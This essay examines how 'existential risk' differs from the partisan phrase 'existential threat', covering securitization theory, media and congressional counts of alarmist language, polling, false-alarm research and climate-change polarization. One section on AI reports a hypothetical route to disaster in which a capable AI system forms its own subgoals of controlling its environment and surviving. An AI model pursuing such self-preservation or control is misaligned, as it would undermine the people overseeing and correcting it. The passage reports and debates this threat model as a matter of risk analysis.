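# Existential Risk in Political Debate and Cross-Party Coalitions on Long-Term Threats

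## What "existential" means and how the word could help or hinder agreement

"Existential risk" is a term from philosophy and risk research for a danger that could end humanity or permanently and drastically reduce its future potential. Politicians use the looser phrase "existential threat" for anything that might destroy something they value, such as a state, a democracy, a way of life or their own party. People have used both terms for nuclear war, climate change, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence, so a voter who hears "existential" often cannot tell which meaning the speaker intends.

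The confusion matters in practice because governments deal with dangers of this size through treaties, laws and budgets, which in a divided legislature usually need votes from more than one party. Constant talk of existential threats might make those votes harder to win, or blunt warnings might help win them. Most of the evidence for either view comes from the United States, which has a two-party system, and it may not apply well to countries where several parties share power.

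### Two meanings of one word

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defined existential risks more briefly as "risks that threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential." Extinction is the plainest case, but Ord also includes a worldwide collapse from which civilization never recovers and a dystopia with no way out. The definition excludes many catastrophes, including even a terrible new dark age if people eventually recovered from it.

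One episode of the Cold War fits both meanings. On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, an American warship dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. The submarine had no radio contact, and its crew did not know whether war had begun. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the crew to ready a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer agreed. On the three other Soviet submarines sent to Cuba, the agreement of those two officers would have been enough. But B-59 happened to carry the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused. Ord judges that a strike would most likely have led to nuclear retaliation and then to full-scale nuclear war, the only kind the United States had planned for. Such a war would have threatened both the survival of the two states and the future of the species.

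Bostrom imagined a Nazi-style Reich that lasts a decade, a case that fits only the political meaning. It is not an existential risk because humanity could recover from it. But it could be the end of the ethnic groups it persecuted, and a member of one of those groups could correctly call it an existential threat. Bostrom also classed a conventional world war as "endurable", adding that the word does not mean acceptable. Many researchers would call such a war a global catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of very great harm worldwide, whether or not humanity would recover.

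The technical notion is also imprecise. Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), surveys the possible definitions and finds it "not completely clear what this notion amounts to." One choice is whether to judge a catastrophe by how things finally turn out or by how much it worsens the outlook at the time. Suppose a war destroys every industrial society and leaves the survivors an even chance of rebuilding. The war would immediately count as an existential catastrophe if judged by the outlook, but if judged by the final outcome, nobody could say for centuries whether it was one.

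### From alarm to exceptional measures

In political science, securitization theory describes what happens when someone declares a danger to survival. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set it out in their 1998 book, *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. As Baele and Thomson reconstruct it in *Securitization Theory*, the process starts when a speaker claims that an issue endangers the survival of something valued, such as the state or civilization. The speaker may be a political leader, a bureaucracy, a lobbyist or a pressure group. An audience then accepts or rejects the claim. If it accepts both the danger and the need for extraordinary action, leaders can take measures that ordinary procedure would not allow.

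A president who says that migration threatens the nation's survival and asks for emergency powers is making what Buzan and his coauthors called a "securitizing move." Securitization succeeds only if legislators and voters accept the claim and let the president bypass the usual rules. Otherwise, migration remains an ordinary dispute about borders. The outcome depends partly on timing and the speaker's standing.

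Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde saw successful securitization as mostly bad because it narrows the room for argument, and they preferred to see issues return to normal political bargaining. This matters for cross-party work because opposed parties reach deals by bargaining, and an emergency can either force a bargain or cut it off. Scholars also dispute how exceptional the measures must be for an issue to count as securitized. Floyd recounts in *Extraordinary or ordinary measures* that the three required, in their 1998 book, emergency action that breaks free of rules, and that several later writers questioned whether such a break should be the deciding test. Under the strict test, an alarm that ends in an ordinary statute passed by an ordinary vote is not securitization.

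Much of this work treated the state as the thing to protect, but the political scientist Nathan Sears, in *Existential security* (2020), focused on humankind instead. By "existential threats" Sears meant human-made dangers that could cause anything from the collapse of civilization to human extinction, which is close to the technical meaning. Sears later studied why the great powers accept some warnings about these threats and ignore others. Haydn Belfield, in *Nathan Sears* (2023), lists the cases. The powers agreed that nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and nuclear winter called for extraordinary action. They reached no such agreement on international control of atomic energy, climate change, AI or biodiversity loss. Sears argued that in these failures the powers had put protecting the nation ahead of protecting humanity.

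Framing means presenting a matter so that some aspects of it stand out. Each superpower could describe the nuclear bomb as a danger to everyone or as protection for its own people, and the two descriptions led to opposite policies. AI has been described in the same two ways. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis of twenty-five statements from government agencies, technical bodies and the media, found a tension between national security approaches and accounts of AI as a danger to all humanity. The two frames need not always conflict. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, points out that a failure to protect civilization from nuclear war would also defeat national security, which gives a defense-minded politician a reason to join a coalition on long-term threats.

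Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, are warier. They argue that somebody has to speak for "humanity" and that powerful states may pass off their own interests as everyone's. They also distinguish a threat, which is imminent and has a direct cause, from a risk, which may be distant and uncertain. Emergency powers against an invading army can lapse when the army leaves, but powers against possible future harm have no obvious end date, so politicians of any party may balk at them.

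### Attention and party loyalty

People can believe in a danger and still give it little thought. Salience is the attention and weight that the public or politicians give an issue compared with others. *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of a journal article on the history of the bomb, reports that many Americans and Russians surveyed gave nuclear war a sizable chance of killing them, yet most did not name it among their country's biggest problems. In 1986, Howard Schuman and colleagues suggested that this was because respondents saw unemployment as an immediate problem and nuclear war as a distant one, and because they felt they could do nothing about nuclear war.

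A partisan cue is a signal, usually from a party leader, that shows supporters which position their side holds. Few voters have time to study virology or machine learning, so they may form an opinion based on a cue before any argument persuades them. A cue can also reverse opinion on a measure even when its content has not changed.

Issue ownership is the public's belief that one party handles an issue better than the other. American voters have tended to trust Republicans more on national defense and Democrats more on the environment. A party benefits when debate turns to an issue it owns, so its opponent has reason to change the subject. When one party clearly owns a danger, politicians may therefore give many speeches about it but sponsor few bills across party lines.

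A cross-partisan coalition is an alliance of people who act together on one issue while keeping their party loyalties and other disagreements. A religious conservative and a trade unionist can back the same bill for unrelated reasons and still disagree about taxes or abortion. But each must be able to defend the alliance to their own side, which gets harder once the cause sounds like the other side's.

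### Four ways the label could do damage

Overuse makes the word less informative. Suppose that one public issue in a thousand really endangers humanity, and that speakers always call it existential. If they also use the word for one in a hundred ordinary issues, an issue called existential has about a 9 percent chance of endangering humanity. If they use it for half of all ordinary issues, the chance drops to 0.2 percent, and listeners can reasonably ignore the word. These figures are invented, but overuse lowers the chance whatever the figures are. Wæver made a similar complaint about the word "security" in 1995, in a passage that Baele and Thomson quote. He wrote that scholars were widening the term "until it encompasses the whole social and political agenda."

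Speakers can also lose credibility. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, told the television journalist Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that Cooper need not worry about that scenario, and that a constant focus on "end-of-the-world fantasies" had made matters worse. Coxon said "might," but listeners may remember only the five years. If an extinction warning came true, nobody would be left to give the speaker credit, so audiences can only look back on warnings that have not come true.

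The same episode shows how a danger can become associated with one party. Marcus disagreed with Coxon about extinction but objected to a campaign against him, apparently from the right, that included a thread portraying him as a Democratic operative without real evidence. Such a label works as a partisan cue. Republicans who believe it don't have to examine what Coxon said about the laboratories, and a Republican legislator who agrees with him now has to explain why.

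Existential risks also compete with other concerns for attention, which Ord calls "scarce and precious." Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) argues that, because resources are limited, policymakers and researchers should spend most of their time on more urgent AI harms. This objection depends on worry about one AI danger leaving less concern for the others. It fails if that worry instead makes people more attentive to them, and the commentary offers no measurement that would settle the question.

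### The case for saying it plainly

The opposite hypothesis is that a true alarm, stated plainly, moves people. Securitization theory gives it some support, since a successful move lifts an issue above ordinary political business. Belfield allows that such a move may be necessary to motivate action and international cooperation, but warns that it can also justify illegitimate or counterproductive policies. On Sears's list, the powers acted where they accepted the alarm. That is weak evidence on its own, because they may have accepted the alarms that required the least of them. A ban on new nuclear states, for instance, required little of the existing ones. Belfield also doubts one of the successes, the Biological Weapons Convention, because the Soviet Union cheated on it and built the largest biological weapons program in history.

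Understating a risk can also do harm, as the early history of the atomic bomb shows. When the weapon was new, people disagreed about whether it endangered humanity. President Truman was only half persuaded, according to *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, and Stalin seems never to have considered international control. By the time most people recognized the danger, institutions had grown up around the weapons and made them hard to remove. If people wait for consensus before giving a warning, it may come too late. Yet leading scientists did warn plainly of the danger in the 1940s, some of them calling for world government, and although they got a hearing, they lost the argument and no treaty followed.

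A campaigner who fears human extinction but talks only about consumer protection will tend to get only consumer protection policies. If listeners later discover the real worry, they have grounds to distrust the campaigner, so softening the message does not reliably protect credibility.

Party loyalty is less of an obstacle to agreement on a danger to everyone than on most things that politicians call existential. To accept the charge that their own party threatens the nation's survival, voters have to see themselves as part of the danger. Accepting a warning about a pandemic or a nuclear exchange doesn't require this, because every voter is a potential victim. In May 2023, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The statement was easy to sign because it accused nobody and proposed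 no law, but any policies still had to be negotiated. By the 2025 Paris summit on AI, Brookings noted, policymakers had moved away from existential risks.

The two hypotheses conflict less than they appear to. Three of the four kinds of damage can come from using the label "existential" carelessly or constantly, whereas the case for alarm concerns a specific claim. A speaker can drop the word and still say that a technology might kill everyone, how it might do so, and what a legislature could do about it. Researchers can test part of this by showing different wordings to comparable groups, as they have done with messages about AI.

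### Whether AI belongs among existential risks

All of this assumes that the alarm is warranted, which people dispute in the case of AI. Those who think advanced AI could end humanity are mostly worried about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell warned in 2014 that people might be unable to control such systems. Brookings summarizes one route to disaster described by Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, in which developers give a capable system a goal and the system forms subgoals of its own, such as controlling its environment or surviving. Ord thinks that AI and biotechnology may pose much greater risks this century than nuclear war or climate change. Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads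 alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at above 10 percent.

Franzen disagrees, and worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people. Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls AI extinction a story that the industry has imposed. Steven Pinker, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), distinguishes AI safety from AI doom. Other sceptics have argued mainly about timing. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said in 2024 that general intelligence would take years, maybe decades, and in 2015 Andrew Ng reportedly compared the worry to fear of overpopulation on Mars. These arguments have held up worst. In July 2025 the Brookings commentary found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research at the level of an ordinary technician, but AI now does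 a growing share of the leading laboratories' research. That progress weakens the argument that the danger is far off, but it doesn't show that a superintelligent system would turn on people. Brookings accepted that developers would have to face the danger eventually.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping frontier development. A researcher can want that for reasons other than extinction, so this result does not show how many consider AI an existential risk. Neither Bostrom's definition nor Ord's specifies how likely an outcome must be before it counts as a risk. A senator who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand and one who puts it at one in five can therefore both call AI an existential risk and want quite different laws.

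## "Existential threat" as a phrase in American party politics

For *Our dangerous addiction to political hyperbole* (The Week, 2019), Damon Linker traced the phrase "existential threat" using a Google tool that charts how often phrases appear in books. Authors began using it in the late 1950s, but it stayed rare until the early 1980s. Its use rose sharply over the next two decades, and even faster from the turn of the millennium to 2008, when the data ended. Linker suspected that the rise had continued, and attributed it to activists, opinion journalists and social media users who exaggerate to be heard.

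The GDELT Project's *We're Talking More And More About 'Existential Threats' Since 2014* measured how much airtime on CNN, MSNBC and Fox News contained the phrase "existential threat" each month from July 2009. Use of the phrase rose in late 2014 and early 2015, when much of the talk concerned the Islamic State, and the yearly totals across the three channels kept rising steadily. Dhrumil Mehta and Aisvarya Chandrasekar explain in CJR's *The F-Word* that GDELT searches closed captions in fifteen-second segments. The count therefore doesn't distinguish sincere uses of the phrase from mocking ones, or segments about a foreign army from segments about the other party.

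Mehta and Chandrasekar used the same archive to count segments that contained "Trump" together with words such as "authoritarian" or "dictatorial." The number of these segments more than doubled between the 2016 and 2020 election cycles and had increased sharply again by the 2024 campaign. MSNBC broadcast 3,032 of them from 2022 to May 2024, about 3.5 times as many as CNN and 4.5 times as many as Fox. The peaks followed Trump's own remarks, such as the one about being a dictator on "day one," so the count partly reflects what he said.

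The broadest recent count, *Apocalypse Always* (2024) by Rusty Guinn of the website Epsilon Theory, drew on more than 10 million articles from 254 American press and web sources, published between January 1 and mid-October in each of the last four presidential election years. About 1.1 million of the articles had some connection with national elections. A language model searched these for twenty kinds of extreme language, such as calling a candidate a traitor or predicting the end of democracy. The share of text containing such language was nearly four times as high in 2024 as in 2012. The share containing explicit talk of revolution, civil war or armed resistance was 4.6 times as high.

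Guinn also found that the language had stopped fading between elections. When the 2016 and 2020 campaigns began, its use was roughly at the average for the previous campaign, but when the 2024 campaign began, it was 40 percent above the 2020 average. Guinn concedes that the twenty categories are a matter of judgment and that Trump's presence in politics might explain the whole rise.

The closest measure for Congress tracks a related claim, that the government or elected officials are a threat to American democracy. The Pudding, which publishes data-based visual essays, collected every speech in the Congressional Record since 1880 that contained the word "democracy" and had a language model classify the 200 words on either side of its first appearance. Speeches making the claim reached their highest level on record in 2025. Democrats gave such warnings in response to Trump's second-term orders,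 and Republicans such as Representative Tom McClintock replied that the Democrats were crying wolf.

### The other party as the end of the country

The accusation is much older than the phrase. In 1800 the congressional chaplain William Linn warned that electing Thomas Jefferson would destroy religion and loosen all the bonds of society. In 1912 President Taft said that Theodore Roosevelt put the American people "in danger of a dictator." These cases, which Guinn lists among many others, are a reason not to treat the recent counts as the start of something new.

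The best-known modern version came from the right. The Claremont Review of Books published Michael Anton's "The Flight 93 Election" online under a pseudonym on September 5, 2016, according to RealClearBooks' *The Flight 93 Election* (2019). The title refers to the airliner whose passengers fought their hijackers on September 11, 2001. Anton (2016) told conservatives who were reluctant to vote for Trump, "Charge the cockpit or you die."

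Anton started from what conservatives already believed. They complained of crime, failing schools, moral decline and a government out of control, and they held that virtue and order were vital to the nation's survival. Anton reasoned that if they were right, the country must be heading for disaster. Yet they proposed tax credits and more seminars on limited government, which suggested to him that they did not believe their own diagnosis. He thought a Clinton presidency would make the left's victory permanent, chiefly because immigration was changing the electorate. He called Trump "worse than imperfect" but argued that a gamble was better than certain death.

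The argument depends on the word "certain," because if defeat means certain death, a vote for nearly any alternative is justified. Anton admitted that this premise "sounds histrionic" to ordinary conservatives because, in their view, the stakes "are never that high." The essay is also blunt about how such beliefs affect bargaining. Anton complained that the left had been calling everyone to its right Nazis for two generations, and asked how one deals with an enemy who seems bent on one's destruction. "You don't compromise with him or leave him alone," Anton wrote. "You crush him."

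Some conservatives objected. Law & Liberty's *The Flight from Virtue* called the metaphor cruel because it cast millions of fellow citizens as hijackers, and argued that conservatives could not win in the long run without persuading voters in the middle. It also noted that Democrats had taken up similar language for the 2020 campaign. Joe Biden called Trump an "existential threat to America," and Beto O'Rourke said that leaving him in office would be the "end of this democracy." Anton then made the last-chance case again in a book reviewed in Claremont Review of Books' *The Finger in the Dike Election*. Biden won in 2020 and Trump won in 2024, so both parties' voters have now lived under the president they were told would ruin the country. They disagree about how much damage each did, and few of those who gave the warnings would call them false alarms.

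Dictionary.com chose "existential" as its word of the year in 2019. News On 6's *'Existential' Is Dictionary.com's Word Of the Year* reports that searches for it jumped 179 percent after Senator Bernie Sanders called climate change an existential crisis, and that Biden's remark about Trump gave the word another boost. Both men were seeking the Democratic nomination, so a Republican who thought it absurd to apply the word to Trump had some reason to discount its use for climate change too.

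Republicans made the most vivid claims of the 2026 campaign. In September Senator Ted Cruz, discussing the Democrats' move toward progressivism, said he had "never been more frightened for our nation" (Danner, 2026, *Ted Cruz on America's future*). In October Trump told voters in Kansas that the Democratic agenda was "a plan to extinguish Western civilization," and told others in Tennessee that a Democratic victory would bring a depression like that of 1929. Scribner (2026) pointed out in *Trump goes full apocalypse in anti-Dems midterms message* that Trump would keep his veto even if Democrats won Congress. None of these three remarks contains the word "existential," so counts of the phrase probably understate how often politicians make the claim.

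Alarm about a foreign enemy has sometimes brought the parties together. Rosenberg (2025), in *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, recalls that in 1947 Republican senator Arthur Vandenberg purportedly advised Democratic president Harry Truman to "scare the hell out of the American people" about communism. Truman got the money he wanted for Greece and Turkey. A decade later, the Eisenhower administration used the launch of Sputnik to win votes from both parties for a large education bill, though their members had different plans for the schools.

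Such unity is fragile, however. According to research that Rosenberg reviews, external threats have mostly reflected existing divisions, and the lift they give a president's approval can fade within a week or two. They reduce polarization when the threat is vivid and politicians of both parties describe it in the same way, which they cannot do when the supposed threat is the other party. Republicans also turned Truman's alarm against him over China, and to save his European program he had to approve aid to the Chinese Nationalists that he had likened to pouring money down a rat hole.

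### How many voters believe it

In October 2022, NBC News asked American voters whether each party's agenda was a threat that would "destroy America as we know it" unless stopped. The network reported that 81 percent of Democrats said this described their view of the Republican agenda "somewhat well" or "very well," and 79 percent of Republicans said the same of the Democratic agenda. Among independents, 54 percent saw such a threat from Republicans and 43 percent from Democrats, according to The Washington Times (2022).

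Those numbers are striking, but they include people who agreed only "somewhat," and the question is loosely worded. "America as we know it" could refer to the constitution or to the country's character, so a voter could agree without expecting anybody to die.

Narrower questions produce similar splits. While Biden was still expected to be the Democratic candidate, the AP-NORC Center asked how the 2024 election would affect democracy. PBS's *Americans agree that the future of democracy is on the line* reports that 87 percent of Democrats thought another Trump term would harm it and 82 percent of Republicans thought another Biden win would weaken it. About a fifth of adults said democracy was already so broken that the result did not matter.

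Answers also depend on who holds power. A Marist poll for NPR and PBS News, published at the start of July 2025, found that 76 percent of adults saw a serious threat to the future of democracy. With a Republican in the White House, 89 percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans held this view, according to NewsNation's *Three in four say democracy facing serious threat*. OPB's *Most feel democracy is threatened and political violence is a big issue* (2025) reports that 48 percent in the same poll called Iran a major threat to American security, shortly after the United States attacked its nuclear sites. More people saw a serious threat to democracy at home than a major threat from Iran, but the questions were worded differently, so the comparison is only suggestive.

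When pollsters ask people exactly what they fear, the answers are more ordinary. Political Wire's *What Each Party Fears About the Other* (2026) reports on an October 2026 CNBC survey in which Republicans worried that a Democratic Congress would enact socialist policies, raise taxes and weaken border security. Democrats worried about unchecked presidential power, deportations and military action in Iran. Apart from unchecked power, which concerns the system itself, these are issues that legislatures regularly debate and settle by vote. Many people who tell a pollster that the other side will destroy America may therefore be thinking of policies they strongly dislike.

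Americans with politically mixed social circles are somewhat less likely to see the other party's policies as a serious threat to the country. The Survey Center on American Life (2020) found that 72 percent of Democrats who knew only Biden supporters saw Republican policies this way, compared with 60 percent of Democrats with mixed circles. The difference was smaller among Republicans, at 79 percent compared with 74 percent. Knowing people on the other side may reduce fear, or people who fear their opponents may avoid them, and a single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

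### What threat language does to a public

Psychologists have developed a "threat dictionary" to measure alarming language over long periods. Choi, Shrestha, Pan and colleagues (2022) describe it in *When danger strikes*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. It lists 240 English words that people tend to use when they write about threats, including "attack," "crisis," "looming" and "unrest." Earlier researchers had usually compiled such lists by thinking of words themselves, but Choi and colleagues used algorithms to group words with similar meanings in text from Twitter, Wikipedia and randomly chosen websites. They kept the words that most consistently clustered around "threat" in all three sources, as Stanford Graduate School of Business's *Threatening Language Can Be Contagious. This New Tool Tracks Its Spread* (2022) explains. A text's score depends on how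 often these words appear in it.

The researchers checked whether the score tracked real dangers by comparing it with the dates of known events. Threat words in American newspapers rose sharply during the world wars and the Gulf War, and surged when the federal government declared natural disasters. In tweets from 2020, they increased as the COVID-19 pandemic worsened. Michele Gelfand and Virginia Choi report another test in Diplomatic Courier's *How Threatening Are Threats*. Because organized violence has declined over the long run, they expected threat words to have declined too, and they found that decline in 600 million pages of news from 1900 to 2020.

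Newspapers used fewer threat words over the same century in which "existential threat" went from unknown to common, which complicates the claim that alarm has steadily risen. The phrase may have spread because writers substituted it for other alarming expressions, or because they now apply the strongest words to fewer subjects. However, Kay (2023), in *Fear and loathing*, reports an upward trend in threat words over the last eight years of the data, which a statistical forecast extended to about 2040, though with a lot of uncertainty.

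Choi and colleagues then compared the score with other records and found that periods with more threat language also had tighter social norms, higher approval of the sitting president, more hostility to outsiders, more conservative attitudes, lower stock prices and fewer patents. Each additional threat word in a tweet about COVID was associated with an 18 percent higher retweet rate. A politician who wants attention therefore has a reason to sound alarmed, although people may share a message they don't believe.

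These are correlations, and Gelfand told Kay that causation can run either way. Bad news can push down share prices, and a falling market can lead newspapers to use more threat words. The link with conservatism is also limited in scope. *The Association Between Threat and Politics Depends on the Type of Threat* found that the relation between threat and political belief varies with the kind of threat, the kind of belief and the country.

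The public seemed to keep responding to threat language, which is the most relevant result for the question of overuse. If a century of threat words had made Americans numb, the link between those words and presidential approval and social norms would probably be weak. But most peaks in threat language came during real wars and disasters, when people had the events themselves to react to as well as the words. The dictionary has not been used to test how people respond when speakers raise alarms about things that turn out to be minor.

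### Would overuse make people stop listening?

The earlier arithmetic about overuse assumed that speakers label every real danger. Suppose instead that they miss some. Let 1 percent of issues be truly existential, and let speakers call 90 percent of those existential. If *f* is the share of all other issues that they also call existential, the chance that a labelled issue is real is

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × *f*).

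Suppose that 100 of 10,000 issues are real existential threats, and that speakers label 90 of those 100 as existential threats. If speakers also label 1 percent of the other 9,900 issues this way, they add 99 false alarms, and a labelled issue has a 48 percent chance of being a real threat. If they label 30 percent of the others, they add 2,970 false alarms, and the chance falls to 3 percent.

Even then, the label is still informative. An issue picked at random has a 1 percent chance of being a real existential threat, and the label triples that to 3 percent. It becomes useless only if speakers apply it to 90 percent of ordinary issues too. Whether a 3 percent chance is worth acting on depends on the stakes. Most people would ignore a 3 percent chance of a bad tax law but would want somebody to look into a 3 percent chance of human extinction.

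Speakers have reasons to keep *f* high. Rosenberg observes that underestimating a threat can hurt a politician far more than overestimating it, especially in the public's eyes. There are exceptions, as when Barack Obama mocked Mitt Romney in 2012 for calling Russia the country's greatest geopolitical foe. Rosenberg also distinguishes threat inflation, in which speakers knowingly exaggerate, from threat emphasis, in which they believe what they say, though a listener can't tell the two apart from the label alone.

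The model leaves out most of what a sensible listener would use. It treats all speakers alike, although people can learn that one scientist rarely raises an alarm and one senator does so weekly. It leaves out evidence, although a warning with a mechanism and data deserves more attention than a slogan. It also assumes that "existential" has only one meaning and that everyone agrees afterwards about which alarms were false.

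Research on weather warnings gives some idea of how people respond to repeated false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), by Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that, other things being equal, they killed and injured more people where a larger share of past warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share went with 12 to 29 percent more expected deaths. By contrast, *Crying Wolf* (1998), by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, studied coastal residents who faced two hurricane evacuations in the summer of 1996 and found that an unnecessary first evacuation had little influence on whether people left the second time.

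An experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), suggests a remedy. Participants decided whether to salt a town's roads before a possible frost. They followed advice less when it had produced many false alarms, but followed it more and made better decisions when it included the probability of freezing.

This work makes it plausible that overusing warnings leads to disbelief, but political warnings differ from weather warnings. Tornado warnings come from one agency and can be checked the same day, whereas warnings about the other party come from thousands of rivals, and there is no agreed test of whether America as we know it has been destroyed. A Democrat and a Republican who heard the same twenty warnings would disagree about which were false, so each may lose trust only in the other side's speakers. That would hurt a cross-party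 coalition even if nobody grew tired of warnings in general.

Some people discount the claims. Fortune (2024) quotes Daniel Oliver, a 26-year-old independent from near Detroit, on the charge that a candidate wants to destroy democracy: "it doesn't really land for me." *Existential Risk?*, by the commentator John Robb, lists terrorism, the financial crisis and the pandemic as earlier cases in which "existential hype" led to harmful policies, and calls the alarm over AI just as unwarranted. But Robb also had separate arguments about AI, including that the systems were useful tools and not steps toward general intelligence, so the earlier alarms were only part of his reason for disbelief.

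Linker stated the general claim most directly: "The more we exaggerate, the less we believe." The essay does not measure belief. The counts by GDELT, Guinn and The Pudding record only what people said and wrote, and the NBC and AP-NORC polls asked about the parties but did not ask the same people how seriously they took nuclear war or a pandemic. So there is good evidence that alarmed political language has spread, but none of these sources shows that its spread has lowered belief in real dangers. Researchers could test this by showing one group of voters a week of ordinary campaign warnings and another group a week of neutral news, then giving both the same well-documented warning about a pandemic and comparing how many in each group believed it.

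## Climate change: an alarm that became attached to one party

Climate change has one of the longest polling records of the dangers that American politicians call existential. Addressing it initially had support in both parties. In 1988 the Republican presidential candidate, George H. W. Bush, promised to meet the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect." By March 2026 only 6 percent of Republicans told Gallup they worried a great deal about climate change.

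### How far apart the parties moved

In *A Cooling Climate for Change* (2013), the political scientist Deborah Guber compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 that asked people how much they personally worried about six environmental problems. In 1990 Democrats, Republicans and independents answered almost identically on all six, including global warming. Guber added up each person's answers to get a score from 0 to 18, then estimated the gap between a conservative Republican and a liberal Democrat who were otherwise alike. The gap was 1.0 point in 1990, 2.1 in 2000 and 4.5 in 2010. By 2010 global warming divided the parties more than any other problem in the survey, including health care and illegal immigration.

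Two questions that Gallup has kept asking show which side moved. The figures for 1998 and 2008 come from Guber and the others from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*

| Gallup question | Year | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of warming have already begun | 1998 | 46% | 47% | 1 |
| | 2008 | 76% | 41% | 35 |
| | 2026 | 82% | 28% | 54 |
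| Human activity is the main cause | 2001 | 72% | 52% | 20 |
| | 2026 | 90% | 28% | 62 |

The gap between Democrats and Republicans over whether global warming had begun grew until 2008 mostly because Democrats became convinced that it had, and it has grown since then mostly because Republicans have become less convinced.

The partisan gap in worry about climate change also widened. The Breakthrough Institute, an environmental research group in California, cites Gallup figures in which the gap between Democrats and Republicans who worried "a great deal" grew from 14 points in 2000 to 49 in 2017. In 2026, 6 percent of Republicans worried that much, the lowest share Gallup has recorded. UPI (2026) reported that 38 percent of Republicans in the same survey worried a great deal about polluted drinking water. Their low concern about climate change therefore does not extend to every environmental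 problem.

Pew Research Center's *Americans on what causes climate change* (2026) reports that 75 percent of Democrats and 21 percent of Republicans attribute climate change mostly to human activity. These shares are lower than Gallup's, probably because Pew also lets people answer that they are not sure or that there is no solid evidence of warming. About four in ten Republicans under 30 hold this view, compared with 8 percent of those aged 65 and over. Pew's *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026) reports that 54 percent of all Republicans support American participation in international efforts on climate change.

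### The phrase came after the gap

The parties were already 35 points apart in 2008 on whether warming had begun. Use of "existential threat" on cable news rose sharply only in late 2014, and Bernie Sanders's remark about an existential climate crisis came in 2019, so the phrase cannot have caused the gap.

The alarm came early enough. Al Gore's 2006 documentary, *An Inconvenient Truth*, presented warming as a planetary emergency, and the Breakthrough Institute's *How “An Inconvenient Truth” Contributed to Partisan Polarization on Climate* reports that the split between the parties' voters grew significantly between 2006 and 2008. The climate writer Joseph Romm disputed this account, citing a chart in which polarization began earlier. The institute replied that Romm's chart compared liberals with conservatives, not Democrats with Republicans, and that party elites had split first and voters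 had followed. Gore had been the Democratic presidential candidate in 2000, so his audience received the alarm and the party label together, and the polls cannot separate their effects.

Beliefs about the cause of warming changed little as the phrase spread after 2014. Pew has found a partisan gap of at least 46 points in every survey since 2016, and the share of Republicans who blame human activity is the same now as it was then. But the average share of Republicans who worried a great deal about warming fell from 15 percent between 2009 and 2016 to 11 percent since. Stronger language from Democrats may have contributed to that decline, but so may Donald Trump, who told Republicans throughout those years that the danger was exaggerated.

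### Leaders, companies and remedies

If voters took their views on climate from party leaders, the Democrats and Republicans who follow politics most closely should disagree most, and they do. In Guber's 2010 data, Democrats who said they understood global warming well were more worried than other Democrats, while Republicans who said so were less worried than other Republicans. Education now shows a similar pattern. Pew finds that 63 percent of Democrats with no more than a high school diploma blame human activity for climate change, compared with 90 percent of Democrats with a postgraduate degree. Among Republicans, the share is about a fifth at every level of education.

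In *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, Tesler (2017) found that following the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of climate scepticism among conservatives, but had no influence on whether they accepted evolution. A general distrust of science would not produce this pattern. Politicians argue about climate far more than about evolution, so conservatives who follow the news hear many more cues on climate.

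Democratic leaders may have influenced Republicans' views on climate change more than Republican leaders did. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, combined nearly 200 opinion polls with an automated analysis of news coverage from the same years. They found that climate scepticism, including among Republicans, changed along with messages from party leaders, especially Democrats. Because two trends can rise together by chance, they also ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans, and concluded that Republicans were partly reacting against what Democrats said. On this account, when a Democratic president warns of catastrophe, Republicans mainly learn that Democrats believe in it.

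None of this explains why Republican leaders turned away from a cause that Bush had embraced. *Merchants of Doubt* (Oreskes and Conway, 2010) attributes part of this shift to a campaign by industry and conservative think tanks, in which some of the scientists who had defended tobacco went on to dispute the evidence for warming. Later the campaign group Americans for Prosperity, founded with money from the oil and chemicals billionaires Charles and David Koch, got hundreds of politicians to sign a pledge against any climate law that raised government revenue. This explanation is largely compatible with the one about party cues, because companies with money at stake could influence politicians directly, and voters could then follow the politicians without ever hearing from the companies.

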